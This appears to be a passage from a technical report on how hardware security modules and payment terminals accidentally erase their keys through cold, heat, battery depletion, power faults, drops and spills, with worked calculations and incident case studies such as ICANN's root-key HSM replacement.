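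These limits describe the air around the card, while the tamper sensors measure the temperature inside it. The two differ most when the card is working. Thales tests its Luna HSM for use in surroundings of 0 to 50 °C, but the HSM gives its first heat warning at an internal temperature of 75 °C. Thales attributes the gap partly to the HSM's components, which heat themselves and one another by an amount that depends on their workload. It also wants a buffer so that the system can briefly exceed normal conditions and recover, and so that staff can act on a rising trend before it causes damage.

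The sensor temperature is roughly the air temperature plus a rise from the card's own heat. The 4769 can draw up to about 23 watts. In air at 40 °C, its module can run 41 °C hotter than the air before the most sensitive card goes into reset, and in air at 25 °C it can run 56 °C hotter. The airflow requirement keeps the rise within those limits. If a server fan stops, the module can overheat while the room stays at 25 °C, so monitoring only the room temperature would miss the fault.

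A card in storage produces almost no heat, so its internal temperature gradually approaches that of the air. At the upper shipping limit of 60 °C, it is 28 °C below the lowest temperature at which heat could make it erase its keys. The margin in the cold is only 1 °C. The sensor's nominal lower limit is −38 °C, but with tolerance the most sensitive card could erase its keys at −35 °C, and the shipping limit is −34 °C. A courier who stayed within IBM's limits would not trigger the sensor, but a thermometer error of 1 °C could use up the margin.

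The lower storage limit of 1 °C must have a purpose other than preventing erasure, because it is at least 36 °C above the temperature at which the card erases its keys. IBM gives no reason for the limit, but condensation or the effect of long cold storage on the batteries could plausibly explain it. A card stored at −10 °C for a weekend would be outside its storage limits, but its keys would probably be intact unless the temperature changed too quickly.

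A running card's lower limit of 5 °C is close to the temperature at which the module resets harmlessly, which can be as high as 2 °C. A card installed in an unheated building in winter might not start until the server had warmed up. It would appear to have failed, but its secrets would still be intact.

### Packing a card for the cold

IBM advises customers to ship the 4769 in its original packaging, which consists of a cardboard box, foam, a bag of desiccant, an antistatic bag and bags of isothermal gel. The gel bags should first spend "a reasonable amount of time" at room temperature. IBM recommends the same packaging for travellers whose card might be exposed to extreme temperatures, such as in an aircraft's cargo hold or a parked vehicle. IBM's *Transporting a coprocessor* (2016) gives nearly the same general advice for the older 4767. Neither card has an X-ray sensor, so baggage scanners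 should not trigger a tamper response.

Gel takes a lot of heat to warm and gives up a lot as it cools, so it slows any change inside the box. If the package cools at a rate proportional to the difference between inside and outside, its internal temperature after a time *t* is

*T* = *T*ₐ + (*T*₀ − *T*ₐ) × exp(−*t* / *τ*)

where *T*ₐ is the outside temperature, *T*₀ the starting temperature and *τ* a time constant that grows with the amount of gel and insulation. IBM publishes no value for *τ*, so the following figures are only an illustration. Take a box that starts at 20 °C and stands in air at −45 °C, and a card that erases its keys at −35 °C. With a time constant of one hour, the card would reach that temperature in just under two hours. With five hours, it would take more than nine.

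The gel also reduces the initial rate of cooling in this example from 65 °C an hour to 13 °C an hour, which would help avoid triggering a rate-of-change sensor. If the contents of the box started at 0 °C because the gel came from a cold warehouse, the nine hours would shrink to about seven and a half, which is a good reason to bring the gel to room temperature first. It would also make sense to let a cold box warm up before opening it, although IBM does not give that advice.

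Packing only slows the change in temperature, so a parcel stuck at a freezing depot for several days will end up as cold as the depot. IBM warns that following its guidelines does not guarantee that the card or its data will arrive unharmed, and it makes the customer responsible for any further protection.

### Narrower limits on other devices

The CryptoServer CSe, a card made by the German HSM manufacturer Utimaco, has a much warmer lower limit. According to the *CryptoServer CSe Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2016), its temperature sensors trigger a tamper response below −10 °C or above 60 °C, and the module erases its unencrypted secrets in less than 4 milliseconds. The sensors remain active when the module has no main power. IBM permits shipping at −34 °C, but a CryptoServer CSe could erase its keys during an overnight stop at −15 °C, which is ordinary winter weather in much of Canada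 or Scandinavia.

The upper limits also differ. The inside of a closed car in strong sun can approach 60 °C. This is the top of the IBM card's shipping range and well below its erasure temperature, but the Utimaco card erases its secrets at 60 °C. Utimaco also states that the module stops operating if its internal temperature exceeds 62 °C. If both figures referred to the same sensor, the module would erase its secrets before it became hot enough to stop operating. The 60 °C limit may apply to a different place in the module, but Utimaco does not explain the discrepancy. Until it does, customers should assume that any temperature above 60 °C can erase the keys.

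The CryptoServer CSe meets Level 3 of FIPS 140-2 overall and Level 4 for physical security, the same physical level as IBM's cards. The lower temperature limits at which the two manufacturers' devices trigger erasure nevertheless differ by 28 °C, so a customer can tell very little from the certificate about how a device will fare in the cold.

Thales was more lenient with an older generation of the Luna. According to Thales's documentation, the Luna 6 HSM halted when its card became too hot or too cold and could restart only once the cause had gone. In the standard configuration, a valid login then returned it to service. Customers could also keep part of the recovery secret outside the HSM, which someone then had to present as well. This meant that recovering from an accident required another person, but also that a thief with only the hardware would lack part of the secret.

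Outdoor equipment has to cope with cold for years, not just during delivery. The patent *Secure processor for extreme outdoor temperature conditions* describes a device that heats the area around its secure processor. If the temperature there still falls below a set limit, the device erases its encryption keys. When the device lacks power for the heater, a battery keeps the anti-tamper circuit running. During a long winter power cut, the heater could therefore stop while the sensor stayed active, and the cold might trigger the device to erase its keys.

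### Warnings and recorded incidents

IBM warns about aircraft holds and parked vehicles but does not say that a card has lost its keys in either place. The alarm sequences that Thales publishes for an overheating Luna are also scenarios. These sources establish what the devices will do at a given temperature, but not how often customers' devices reach it.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the hazard is real. IBM puts gel in the box, which suggests that cold during transport is more than a theoretical concern. Entrust's restart procedure for harmless tamper events covers abnormal temperature, and EFTPOS Central lists extreme environments among innocent causes. None of the three gives a count, date or temperature for an actual case, so this evidence cannot support an estimate of how many devices are lost each year.

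Manufacturers may be able to estimate how often temperature triggers tamper sensors. Many tamper circuits record the type and time of an event, so a manufacturer could count the temperature events in returned devices and compare the total with the number of devices sold. Customers have less reason to publish such data, because a bank that announced it had lost an HSM to a broken air conditioner would reveal a weakness in its own operations.

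If a card arrives dead after a cold journey, the cold may have triggered its temperature sensor, but a weak battery or a blow to the box could have had the same result. To attribute the loss to temperature, an investigator would need the event type from the tamper log and a separate temperature record for the journey. The log could be difficult to read on an IBM card, because a hard tamper may leave the card unable to start.

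## Power loss and battery depletion

A power cut should not erase the keys in a tamper-responsive HSM, because a battery takes over when the mains fails. But the battery runs down even if nobody uses the device, and some models lose their keys when it is empty.

### From the mains to the battery

When mains power fails, capacitors in the host's power supply typically hold its output steady for a few hundredths of a second. The voltage then falls, and a monitoring circuit in the HSM puts the processor into reset before it can make errors. Another circuit switches the key memory from the failing supply to the battery. From then on, the battery feeds only the memory, the clock and the tamper sensors, which need a tiny fraction of the processor's current.

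A small capacitor beside the memory usually covers the changeover. It can do so for a time

*t* = *C* × Δ*V* / *I*

where *C* is its capacitance, Δ*V* the voltage the memory can lose without losing data, and *I* the current the memory and sensors draw. With assumed values of 10 microfarads, 0.5 V and 20 microamps, the capacitor lasts a quarter of a second, far longer than the switch needs. If the battery is healthy, the length of the power cut therefore makes little difference to the keys.

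A weak battery can go unnoticed while the mains is on. Entrust's *Physical security of the HSM*, a guide to the nShield network appliances, states that a low-battery message has no effect on performance while the appliance has power, and suggests replacing the part at the next scheduled service. An operator who forgot might see no further sign of trouble until the next power cut, when several appliances of the same age could fail together.

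### Warning and cut-off voltages

A new lithium coin cell supplies about 3 V. Its voltage stays nearly steady for most of its life and then drops quickly, so voltage is a poor measure of the remaining charge until the cell is almost empty. Manufacturers set the low-battery warning just below that steady voltage.

The IBM 4769 issues its low-battery warning at 2.75 V. The most sensitive card could erase its keys at 2.5 V, which leaves staff only 0.25 V in which to act, even though IBM doesn't consider the batteries dead until 2.0 V. The gap between the Luna's warning and its halt is also 0.25 V.

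Entrust's *Maintenance of nShield Hardware* gives an acceptable battery voltage range of 2.46 to 3.55 V for the nShield 5s card, with 3.16 V as an example of a fully charged battery. Customers should ask about a replacement when the voltage is below 2.70 V, and the card reports an error below 2.46 V. The gap between these two thresholds is almost the same as on the IBM card, but the 5s does not treat a low battery as a tamper event.

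These voltages are useful only if someone reads them. On the IBM card, the support software or the customer's own application can query the battery. Entrust provides a command that reports the 5s battery voltage, and the company recommends regular checks, especially after a long period without main power. The battery in a 5s supplies the card's security functions only when main power is off, so a spare card on a shelf uses its battery all the time, while a card in a busy server hardly uses it. A spare kept for emergencies could have less charge left than the cards in use, and no monitoring system would be connected to it.

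### The current that a ten-year life allows

The 4769 has two Renata CR2477 coin cells. A cell of this size typically holds about 950 milliamp-hours, which is an assumption here and not a figure from IBM. The card's voltage limits suit cells connected in parallel, so the pair would hold about 1,900 milliamp-hours. Ten years is 87,660 hours, and the average current that would empty the pair in that time is

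1,900 mAh / 87,660 h ≈ 0.022 mA, or 22 microamps.

Lithium cells also lose roughly 1% of their charge a year with no load. Allowing 10% for this over the decade leaves about 19.5 microamps. An indicator light drawing 5 milliamps would empty both cells in 16 days.

The memory, clock, thermometer, voltage monitors and tamper mesh all share this current. A designer can save power by checking a sensor only at intervals, but an attacker can then work between checks. Low-current memory also saves power, but Skorobogatov's measurements showed that it retains data longer after power is removed.

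The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how long staff have to act on a warning. A card that drew the ten-year average would last another six months if 5% of the charge remained between the warning and the erasure limit, and about five weeks if only 1% remained. IBM's manual does not state how much charge is left at 2.75 V, so operators would be wise to order batteries as soon as the warning appears.

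### Changing the batteries in an IBM card

Batteries that staff can replace extend a card's life, but replacing them can destroy the keys. On the 4769, a USB cable has to power the protected memory while both cells are out. IBM sells no replacement kit, and the customer supplies the cable, a powered USB device and two new Renata cells, the only ones that fit the connector.

The procedure has seven main steps:

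1. Shut down the server and remove the card, wearing an anti-static wrist strap.
2. Connect the USB cable to the card and check that a green light comes on.
3. Peel the protective label off the battery holder, keeping it for reuse.
4. Remove the old cells.
5. Insert the new cells one at a time, the right way round.
6. Replace the label and disconnect the cable. The light goes out, and the new cells take over.
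7. Return the card to its slot and start the server, which runs the card's self-test.

If the memory loses power during the replacement, the card cannot be recovered. A loose cable could cause this, as could a cell inserted backwards and not noticed before the cable is disconnected. The USB supply could also cut out, since a laptop may cut power to its ports when it goes to sleep, and some power banks switch off when a device draws very little current. A mains-powered USB hub on a protected circuit would be safer.

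The manual's hardware requirements describe the USB connector as for development only and not for customers, but its battery instructions require customers to use it. A technician who had read only the hardware requirements might avoid the one connection that keeps the card powered.

Replacing an HSM's battery is simple, but a mistake can be expensive. A published summary of *Care and Feeding of HSMs* (Pelis, 2025), a talk by a security engineer at the camera company Verkada, compares one battery replacement to bomb disposal. The summary does not identify the HSM or report that the replacement went wrong, so it is better evidence of how nervous the work makes people than of how often they fail.

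### The one-hour limit on nShield appliances

Entrust fits batteries in its products in several ways, each with its own maintenance risk. The nShield 5s card has a battery that the customer can replace, and the older Solo XC card also has one. The network appliances have additional batteries that power the tamper detection around their outer case.

| Appliance | Location of the backup batteries | Effect on fan maintenance |
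|---|---|---|
| Connect XC and nShield 5c | In the fan tray | Removing the tray also removes the batteries |
| nShield 5c 10G | In a separate battery module | Staff can replace single fans without removing the batteries |

Staff can replace the fan tray in a Connect XC or 5c without disconnecting the mains. Entrust recommends putting the appliance on standby with the front button, in which case there is no time limit. If staff disconnect the mains, they must install the new tray within one hour to avoid a tamper event.

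Entrust does not explain what powers the tamper circuit during that hour. A large capacitor could do it. At an assumed 20 microamps and a permitted fall of 0.5 V, an hour would require a capacitance of

*C* = *I* × *t* / Δ*V* = 0.00002 × 3,600 / 0.5 ≈ 0.14 farads,

which is within the range of the small supercapacitors that keep clocks running in household appliances. If the reserve does come from a capacitor, it would shrink as the capacitor aged, and a careful operator would not plan to use the full hour.

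Technicians often unplug a machine before working inside it, but unplugging one of these appliances starts the countdown. A technician might remove the tray and only then discover that the replacement is in another building or has weak batteries too. Entrust guarantees at least three years of battery life without mains power and warns that an appliance may need a new tray after long storage.

Entrust says to replace the fan tray immediately if several fans fail, and the appliance shuts down if both fans in a pair fail. Staff would then be under pressure to remove the tray, which also holds the batteries. The 5c 10G avoids this problem by separating the fans from the batteries. It can also keep running with two of its four fans working, so staff have time to recover if they remove the wrong one.

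Power supplies are less of a concern because each appliance has two, and staff can replace one while the other keeps the appliance and its tamper detection running. The Connect XC and 5c sound an alarm when one supply loses power, but the 5c 10G does not. Operators may not hear an alarm in a noisy server room anyway, so they need to check the electronic alerts.

If staff exceed the hour, they can keep using the appliance after administrators restore its keys, as they would after any other tamper event at the case. The IBM card cannot be recovered this way after a failed battery replacement.

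### Maintenance across a large fleet

A small risk per battery replacement adds up when an operator has many devices. Consider 100,000 modules, a number that a large AI company could reach if every accelerator had its own battery-backed protection. Suppose that each module needs new batteries once in ten years and that the work is spread evenly. Suppose also that one replacement in a thousand goes wrong and that each mistake destroys a module. The number lost is then

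100,000 / 10 × 0.001 = 10 modules a year.

The fleet size, service interval and error rate are all assumptions, and no manufacturer's figures support the 0.1%. At an error rate of 1%, the operator would lose 100 modules a year. Labour may cost more than the lost modules. If each replacement takes half an hour, 10,000 a year would take 5,000 hours, or about three full-time jobs.

Neglected batteries could cause more erasures than mistakes made while replacing them. If staff missed the warning on 1% of the modules over the decade, 1,000 would erase their secrets, an average of 100 a year. This is ten times the number of maintenance errors in the example.

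Assuming an even spread is also optimistic, because if an operator installs most of its modules in one year, most of the batteries will run down together. Staff would then have to make 100,000 replacements in a short period, and a systematic mistake, such as using an unsuitable power bank, could destroy a whole batch before anyone noticed. Staff can limit the damage by successfully restarting each module before they open the next.

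Accelerators lose much of their commercial value within a few years, so an AI operator who retires them after five or six years might never need to replace a battery that lasts ten. Hardware that spends part of that time in a warehouse or passes to a second owner would be more likely to outlast its battery.

### The batteries behind the internet's root key

The clearest public example of planning for battery depletion comes from ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names and addresses. ICANN manages the root key-signing key for DNSSEC, a system of digital signatures that lets computers check that nobody has altered a reply from the internet's directory of names. Each level of the directory authenticates the keys of the level below, so every check ultimately depends on the root key.

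In 2015, ICANN held this key in four HSMs, two on each coast of the United States, and announced that it would replace them because of their batteries (ICANN, 2015). All four reported batteries in good condition, and the batteries were expected to last ten years from manufacture. But the manufacturer's warranty covered only five years from first use, and the HSMs had been in service since 2010.

The batteries were inside the units, and only the manufacturer could replace them. ICANN chose to buy new HSMs so that the key material would not leave its secure facilities. Staff would transfer the key during scheduled ceremonies, with at least three trusted representatives of the internet community taking part. The old and new HSMs would run in parallel for a time, giving ICANN eight working copies.

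ICANN was worried that all four batteries might run down at about the same time because the HSMs had similar production dates, so it asked for replacements with different manufacturing dates and batteries from different production runs. Having four devices protects well against independent faults, but less well against faults with a common cause. If each battery had a hypothetical 1% chance of failing independently in a given period, the chance that all four failed would be one in 100 million. If a bad production batch or shared age caused them to fail together, the chance could be close to one in a hundred.

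Batteries were again a consideration when the manufacturer stopped making the replacement model. ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024) lists among its selection criteria that the device can be stored for extended periods without external power and without losing keys. The old model met FIPS 140-2 Level 4. ICANN chose the Thales Luna USB HSM 7, which was then in review for Level 3 of the newer standard.

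ICANN reasoned that continuous tamper monitoring needs a constant power source and that reliance on long-life batteries "can be a single point of failure". It also concluded that, if intruders reached the HSMs, its response would be the same for either level. ICANN preferred the Luna to the other finalist, a Utimaco model, because of the Luna's built-in display and its method of backing up keys to a dedicated HSM, not because of batteries.

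ICANN's decision suits ICANN better than it would suit most other owners. Its HSMs sit in safes inside guarded facilities, and several people must be present to use them, so the sensors in each device are one of many layers of protection. An AI accelerator would have no such protection against its owner.

Switching HSM manufacturers took much longer than replacing the batteries would have. The old HSMs could not export the root key to another manufacturer's devices, so ICANN had to create a new key and introduce it to computers around the world. ICANN planned to generate the key in 2024 and start using it in October 2026. Near the end of the process, Wessels and Arends wrote in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* that it had gone smoothly.

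IANA, the ICANN function that operates the root key, also has a plan for losing access to both facilities. Under its *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025), staff would generate a temporary key in another HSM elsewhere and film the event as evidence. With several HSMs, separate backups and this last resort, one flat battery should never cause the loss of the root key.

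### Voltage and glitch detectors

A power supply can also trigger a tamper sensor accidentally while it is still on. Heavy loads, faulty regulators and electrical noise all change its voltage, and attackers do the same on purpose. In a glitch attack, someone briefly disturbs the supply or clock to make a processor err at a chosen moment, such as when it checks a password.

Low voltage causes errors because transistors switch more slowly. A processor works in steps set by its clock, and each signal must reach its destination before the next clock edge. If the voltage dips, even for much less than a microsecond, a signal may arrive late, and the processor then stores the old value instead of the new one.

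Designers usually add a filter to a voltage detector to remove brief noise, but the filter can also hide a brief attack. If a supply falls suddenly from *V*₀ to *V*₁, a basic filtered detector with a limit at *V*ₜ responds after

*t* = *τ* × ln[(*V*₀ − *V*₁) / (*V*ₜ − *V*₁)]

where *τ* is the filter's time constant. Take a 5 V supply that falls to 3 V, a limit of 4.76 V and an assumed time constant of 10 microseconds. The detector responds after about 1.3 microseconds, so it would miss an attack that lasted a tenth of a microsecond. With a time constant a hundred times shorter, it would respond in 13 billionths of a second and catch the attack. It would also react to many harmless dips that the slower filter had hidden.

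*Tamper Resistance – a Cautionary Note* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1996) describes a family of early smartcard processors with a detector for low clock frequency, meant to stop an attacker from slowing the clock and following the program one step at a time. But the clock often fluctuated wildly when a card first received power and its supply was still settling. This caused so many false alarms that the card's operating system stopped using the detector and left the choice to application programmers, few of whom turned it on.

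*Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors* (Kömmerling and Kuhn, 1999) proposed a more precise detector that would respond if no clock edge arrived within a set time, such as half a microsecond. The detector would also be part of the normal start-up sequence. A reset would deliberately slow the internal clock, which would trigger the detector, and the detector's output would then complete the reset. Because the processor could not start unless the detector worked, an attacker could not simply disable it, and a programmer could not leave it off for convenience.

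Newer detectors measure voltage and also how a disturbance affects timing. Intel added a tunable replica circuit to its 12th-generation Core processors to protect their security engine. The circuit sends a signal along a delay line that imitates the timing of ordinary logic. If the signal arrives late, the voltage, clock or temperature may have changed enough to cause errors elsewhere. The circuit can therefore respond to several kinds of attack without a separate sensor for each.

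Normal events also change a processor's timing. When part of a chip wakes from a low-power state, its current rises suddenly and the voltage briefly dips. Intel therefore adjusts the delay during calibration so that the sensor ignores normal power transitions but detects disturbances large enough to corrupt data. The delay must be short enough to avoid false alarms but long enough to catch attacks. Calibration on real chips can reduce the uncertainty, but later changes in workload or power supply could produce transitions that the tests did not include.

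A mild response limits the harm from the remaining false alarms. When low voltage on the 5 V supply causes an IBM card to reset, the processor cannot act on a corrupted result, and a bad power supply does not destroy the keys. But an attacker can try again after each reset, so a designer might permit a few resets and then require an administrator to investigate.

### The German health card key

In 2009, an HSM failure destroyed a root key for Germany's electronic health card, which was still being tested. *HSM outage causes root CA key loss* (Gutmann, 2009), a post to a cryptography mailing list, summarised a report by the German news service heise. Without the key, the operators could no longer sign or revoke certificates, the digital documents that verify the identity of a card or user.

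The damage was smaller than it first appeared. Kelm (2009), of the German security consultancy BFK, thought the mistake was stupid but reported that the operators were stressing that it was a test environment and that only "a few hundred test cards" were affected. No patients appear to have lost access to anything.

None of these posts gives the cause of the failure. A flat battery, a broken component, a software fault, an operator's error or a tamper response could each have made the key unavailable. The case is therefore not evidence of an accidental trigger, but it does show what happens when an HSM holding the only usable copy of an important key fails.

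Another list member argued that after such a loss in a live system, the operator would have to build a new certificate authority and distribute its certificate, which would be annoying and perhaps costly but not a security problem. Gutmann replied that the health card did not use certificates in the usual way, and that its key worked more like the master key of a cash-machine network, so the system could not continue without it. He added that replacing even a conventional root key was so disruptive that one trial had to rebuild the entire system.

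In the same discussion, Schiller (2009), the network manager at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave an example of better preparation involving the root key for a certificate system shared by American universities. Its creators generated the key outside an HSM and loaded it into two HSMs. They then split it mathematically into five shares, any three of which could reconstruct it, and gave each share to a different person on a CD. Each CD held thousands of copies of its share and the source code of the program for combining the shares.

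This arrangement could survive the loss of both HSMs and two of the CDs, but the key had existed for a time outside protected hardware, and any three shareholders could conspire to rebuild it. Schiller said that the group was supposed to check every few years that the CDs were still readable, and that it was "probably time to do that now".

### Other power-related incidents

Well-documented cases of a power fault erasing a production HSM are hard to find. No dated public report from a certificate authority, DNSSEC operator or bank appears to describe a flat battery or power cut that destroyed live keys, though such cases may occur without becoming public.

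The consultancy PKI Solutions reports that it commonly found failed Thales and Entrust HSMs at its customers' sites, although it does not give causes or a count. Many customers had installed HSMs in pairs and did not know that one had stopped, because the other kept the service running. A battery failure could easily go unnoticed in the same way. The customer would then depend on a single HSM, possibly with a battery of the same age.

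The best-documented recent HSM incident at a DNSSEC operator was unrelated to power. On 5 May 2026, DENIC, which runs Germany's .de domains, had an outage of about three hours, according to its *Final Report* (2026). According to Patch Day Alert's *The .de outage was a TLD postmortem, not a patch you missed* (2026), faulty software had generated a different signing key in each of three HSMs instead of copying one key to all of them. DENIC had published only one of the matching public keys, so computers that checked the signatures rejected many of DENIC's replies.

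The loss of a signing key has a more gradual effect, because signatures made before the loss remain valid until they expire. *Disaster Recovery with DNSSEC* (Ubbink, 2021) describes the consequences for the Dutch .nl registry, which used two HSMs so that either could take over from the other. If the keys disappeared from both, the registry could no longer update its directory, and domains would begin to fail as their signatures expired. About 60% of the resolvers in the Netherlands (the servers that look up names for users) checked signatures and would have been affected.

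SIDN, which runs .nl, changed its settings to allow more time for recovery. Its *Disaster recovery with DNSSEC* describes renewing each signature when it has eight days left and checking every five hours for signatures due for renewal. If the HSMs lost their keys just before a check, the oldest signatures would still be valid for about seven days and 19 hours. That should give staff time to install another HSM and restore the keys from a backup. SIDN also generates keys up to a year ahead and backs up the new ones every six months.

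## Drops, vibration, movement and liquids

Most of the evidence on knocks and spills comes from payment terminals, because shop staff and customers handle them all day and very few of those people are attackers. Unlike an HSM, which usually stays in a rack or a safe, a terminal may fall off a counter, travel in a waiter's apron or get wet during cleaning, and its tamper sensors stay on throughout.

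### Switches, contacts and conductors

A case-opening switch is a contact that the closed case holds shut. When the manufacturer screws the two halves of a terminal together, part of the case presses a conductive pad onto the circuit board and completes a circuit. If the halves separate, the pad springs back, the circuit opens and the terminal erases its keys.

The strength of the spring is a compromise. Quinque, Yuen and Cochran (2014) explain in *Tamper Switch Actuator Arrangement*, a patent granted to the Canadian arm of the terminal maker Ingenico, that a compressed spring keeps the contact reliably closed but makes the switch slower to respond when somebody opens the case. Moulded plastic cases also vary slightly in size, so a switch that is too sensitive might open in a terminal that nobody has tampered with. The patented design uses one rubber part to hold a protective sleeve against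 the board and another to carry the contact, which lifts away while the sleeve is still in place.

Other conductors must never touch, such as the guard conductors that Quinque and colleagues describe beside the switch. These detect a piece of metal slid in to keep the circuit closed. Barrowman, Mirkazemi-Moud and colleagues (2015), in *Point of sale terminal having enhanced security*, describe a similar case-open switch for Verifone, another terminal maker. Its first claim covers contacts arranged as concentric rings, at least one of which is an anti-tampering contact. A terminal of this kind can therefore register tampering when a closed circuit opens or when two separate circuits meet.

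The tamper mesh covers the areas between the switches. One terminal design listed by PatentHub has a flexible conductive film around its circuit boards, and a break in the film triggers the tamper circuit. In *Tamper proofing review the iZettle card payment terminal*, the security firm Pen Test Partners took apart a small card reader and found a tamper grid over the keys. Rubber strips with conductive layers connected the grid to the main board, and a plastic part near the screws held down a small button. The strips and the button depend on steady pressure from the case.

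Each extra contact is another place where an accident can trigger a response. If a drop has a probability *q* of disturbing any one contact, and the terminal has *n* contacts that behave independently, the probability of at least one disturbance is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

With a hypothetical eight contacts and a 1% risk for each, the result is about 7.7%.

Routine maintenance can open a case switch too. Thales' *HSM Tamper Behavior* describes a network appliance on which staff can clean the air filter freely, but opening the panel that retains the fans registers as a tamper. The HSM then rejects all communication, and an alarm follows within 30 seconds. Thales discourages customers from replacing a fan unless they have good reason to think it is faulty.

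### What a fall does to a contact

When a terminal hits the floor, the case stops before the parts inside it do. If the deceleration is constant, its size is

*a* = *g* × *h* / *d*

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *h* the height of the fall and *d* the distance over which the case stops. A terminal that falls 1.22 metres (four feet) and stops within 2 millimetres decelerates at 610 times gravity. At that rate, a contact weighing a tenth of a gram needs a force of about 0.6 newtons to keep it against the board. A spring that pressed with 0.5 newtons would let it lift. The same spring would hold after a fall from a 90-centimetre counter, which requires only 0.44 newtons. All of these figures except gravity are illustrative, but they show how a modest difference in height could decide the outcome.

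The landing position also matters, because an impact that pulls one contact off the board presses a contact on the opposite side more firmly against it. Quinque's design suits switches on both sides of a board, and with that arrangement a flat landing on either face would loosen one switch.

In this example the impact lasts less than a millisecond. A designer could make the circuit ignore a contact that opens so briefly with little loss of security, because nobody can open a case and reach the keys in that time. Lasting damage may therefore cause more lockouts than a bouncing contact. A fall can crack a mesh conductor, shift a rubber strip or leave the two halves of the case slightly apart, and the terminal may look undamaged from outside. Twisting or squeezing the case could also move the contacts without a fall, which fits with EFTPOS Central listing casing pressure as a cause.

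### Liquids and dirt

Liquid can connect conductors that should be separate. Tamper circuits are especially vulnerable to this because they use such tiny currents. Suppose that a guard conductor is held at 3 V through a resistor of one million ohms. If a film of dirty water connects it to ground through 100,000 ohms, the voltage falls to

3 V × 100,000 / 1,100,000 ≈ 0.27 V,

which the circuit cannot distinguish from a deliberate short. The water carries less than 3 microamps, so a spill far too small to stop the rest of the terminal from working could still trigger a tamper response. Salts and corrosion may also leave a conductive path after the water has dried.

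A crumb can open a tamper circuit by holding a contact off the board, and damp or metallic dust can short one by bridging two conductors. In its security policy for the D230, a handheld payment terminal, the Chinese manufacturer PAX tells users to keep the device away from humidity, dust, direct sunlight and high temperatures, and specifies humidity of 5 to 96% without condensation. Condensation could form when a cold terminal is brought into a warm, humid shop.

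### The causes that companies name

Nearly every company lists drops as a possible cause of accidental triggering, including the manufacturers PAX, in *Why does my terminal say Attacked, Triggered, or PED Tampered?*, and WizarPOS, in *Learning Tampered Events*. According to PayJunction's *Smart Terminal Keeps Rebooting*, a sharp blow is often the cause. EFTPOS Central calls physical shock one of the most common causes.

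Of these sources, only MyTime's *Ingenico*, a support page from a supplier of appointment software, gives a drop height. It describes a typical case as a fall of more than four feet onto a hard surface. It also lists liquid from improper cleaning and objects other than cards in the card slot. ROLLER, which supplies software to leisure venues, adds spilled drinks and other liquids, as well as dirt, dust and debris inside the terminal.

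PAX warns that the same message appears when the internal battery is damaged or needs replacing. This is presumably the battery that maintains the keys, not the rechargeable one that runs the screen and printer. Paynt's *PAX terminal errors* lists a separate low-voltage warning during printing, which a merchant can usually fix by charging the terminal. A merchant who confused the two batteries might keep charging a terminal that had already erased its keys.

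Paynt also names power surges as a cause. The D230's voltage sensor has limits of 2.1 V and 4.2 V, each ±0.1 V. The terminal's power supply provides 5 V, so the sensor must measure an internal line that a regulator keeps at a lower voltage. A surge that damaged the regulator could put the full 5 V on that line, which is above the upper limit.

Temperature is a less likely cause in these models. PAX gives the same sensor limits for the D230 and the A930, a newer handheld terminal: −40 ± 10 °C and 105 ± 15 °C. The most sensitive terminal could therefore respond at −30 °C or 90 °C. Both models have a storage range of −20 to 70 °C, which leaves a margin of at least 10 °C in the cold and 20 °C in the heat.

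### After the lockout

A triggered D230 displays "PED TAMPERED! ALL KEYS WERE CLEARED" (a PED is a PIN entry device) and a prompt to press Enter to reboot and authorise. The prompt could wrongly lead a merchant to try to fix the terminal, but PAX has its own maintainers repair and unlock it. The user has to stop using the terminal, keep it away from anyone who might investigate it illegally and contact a service centre.

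Terminals from other manufacturers behave similarly. MagTek's *DynaGlass Payment Terminal PCI PTS POI Security Policy* describes a device that erases all keys in its secure processor, locks itself and sounds a buzzer that varies with the type of tamper event. WizarPOS's terminals permanently delete their payment keys. To start recovery, the merchant has to send the company an account of the incident and a file from the terminal.

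Restarting the terminal rarely helps. ROLLER recommends trying it when there is no visible damage, while EFTPOS Central states that neither a restart nor a factory reset can clear a genuine tamper condition. The two pieces of advice are compatible because ROLLER's instructions also cover a maintenance screen, which may have a less serious cause. On PayJunction's terminals, endless restarting is a symptom of the tampered state.

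The merchant then needs a repair or a new terminal. PAX asks for the terminal back for repair, while PayJunction and Paynt replace it. Ingenico repairs typically take four to six weeks, according to MyTime. During the one-year warranty, MyTime offers customers a loan terminal by overnight delivery for $99. Merchants without a working terminal can type in card numbers or charge cards they have on file, but a shop with only one terminal could still lose far more in sales or staff time than the hardware is worth.

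Some companies treat the tamper message more seriously than others. *Tampered*, by the Dutch payments company Adyen, calls it a security breach and tells merchants to stop using the terminal at once. EFTPOS Central is more reassuring, but it too rules out unlocking a terminal remotely. A merchant's report of a drop does not rule out an attack, because a criminal could open a terminal and then drop it to provide an innocent explanation.

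A new terminal can also arrive in this state. PAX tells buyers to check for a tamper message when they first switch on a D230 or A930. According to Oracle's *What if the Terminal Displays TAMPER?*, Oracle handles signs of tampering or shipping damage as a support request if the customer finds them before the first successful transaction. If the tamper message appears after the terminal has been in use, the customer has to order a new one.

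### How much support pages can establish

The evidence on accidental lockouts in terminals comes mostly from support pages, with some from patents and manufacturers' security policies. The support pages are good evidence of what the screen displays and what the customer must do next, and reasonable evidence that a cause occurs. But none of them gives the number of terminals returned, the number in service or the share of lockouts from each cause.

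The risk from a drop cannot be calculated without the missing figures. Suppose a retailer's staff drop 10,000 terminals in a year and 50 of them lock. The risk is 0.5% per drop, but drops would seem very dangerous to the support staff, who hear only about the terminals that lock.

Support staff also depend on what the merchant tells them. A merchant may remember a fall that came before an unrelated battery failure, or may not know that a colleague dropped the terminal the night before. Blaming a drop may also help a seller avoid a warranty claim. Several of the companies supply terminals that other firms make, so their agreement may partly reflect advice from the same manufacturer. MyTime's four-foot figure is best read as a rule of thumb, because the company cites no test and does not specify the model, the landing position or the number of falls.

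Repair centres can identify causes better because they can compare the stored tamper record with cracks, water marks and the battery voltage. But they could still easily mistake a careful attack for a faulty switch.

### Sensors that respond to movement

Some payment HSMs have a motion sensor, which can register tampering when nothing has broken or opened. The sensor protects against a thief who takes the whole HSM to a workshop to study its other defences at length.

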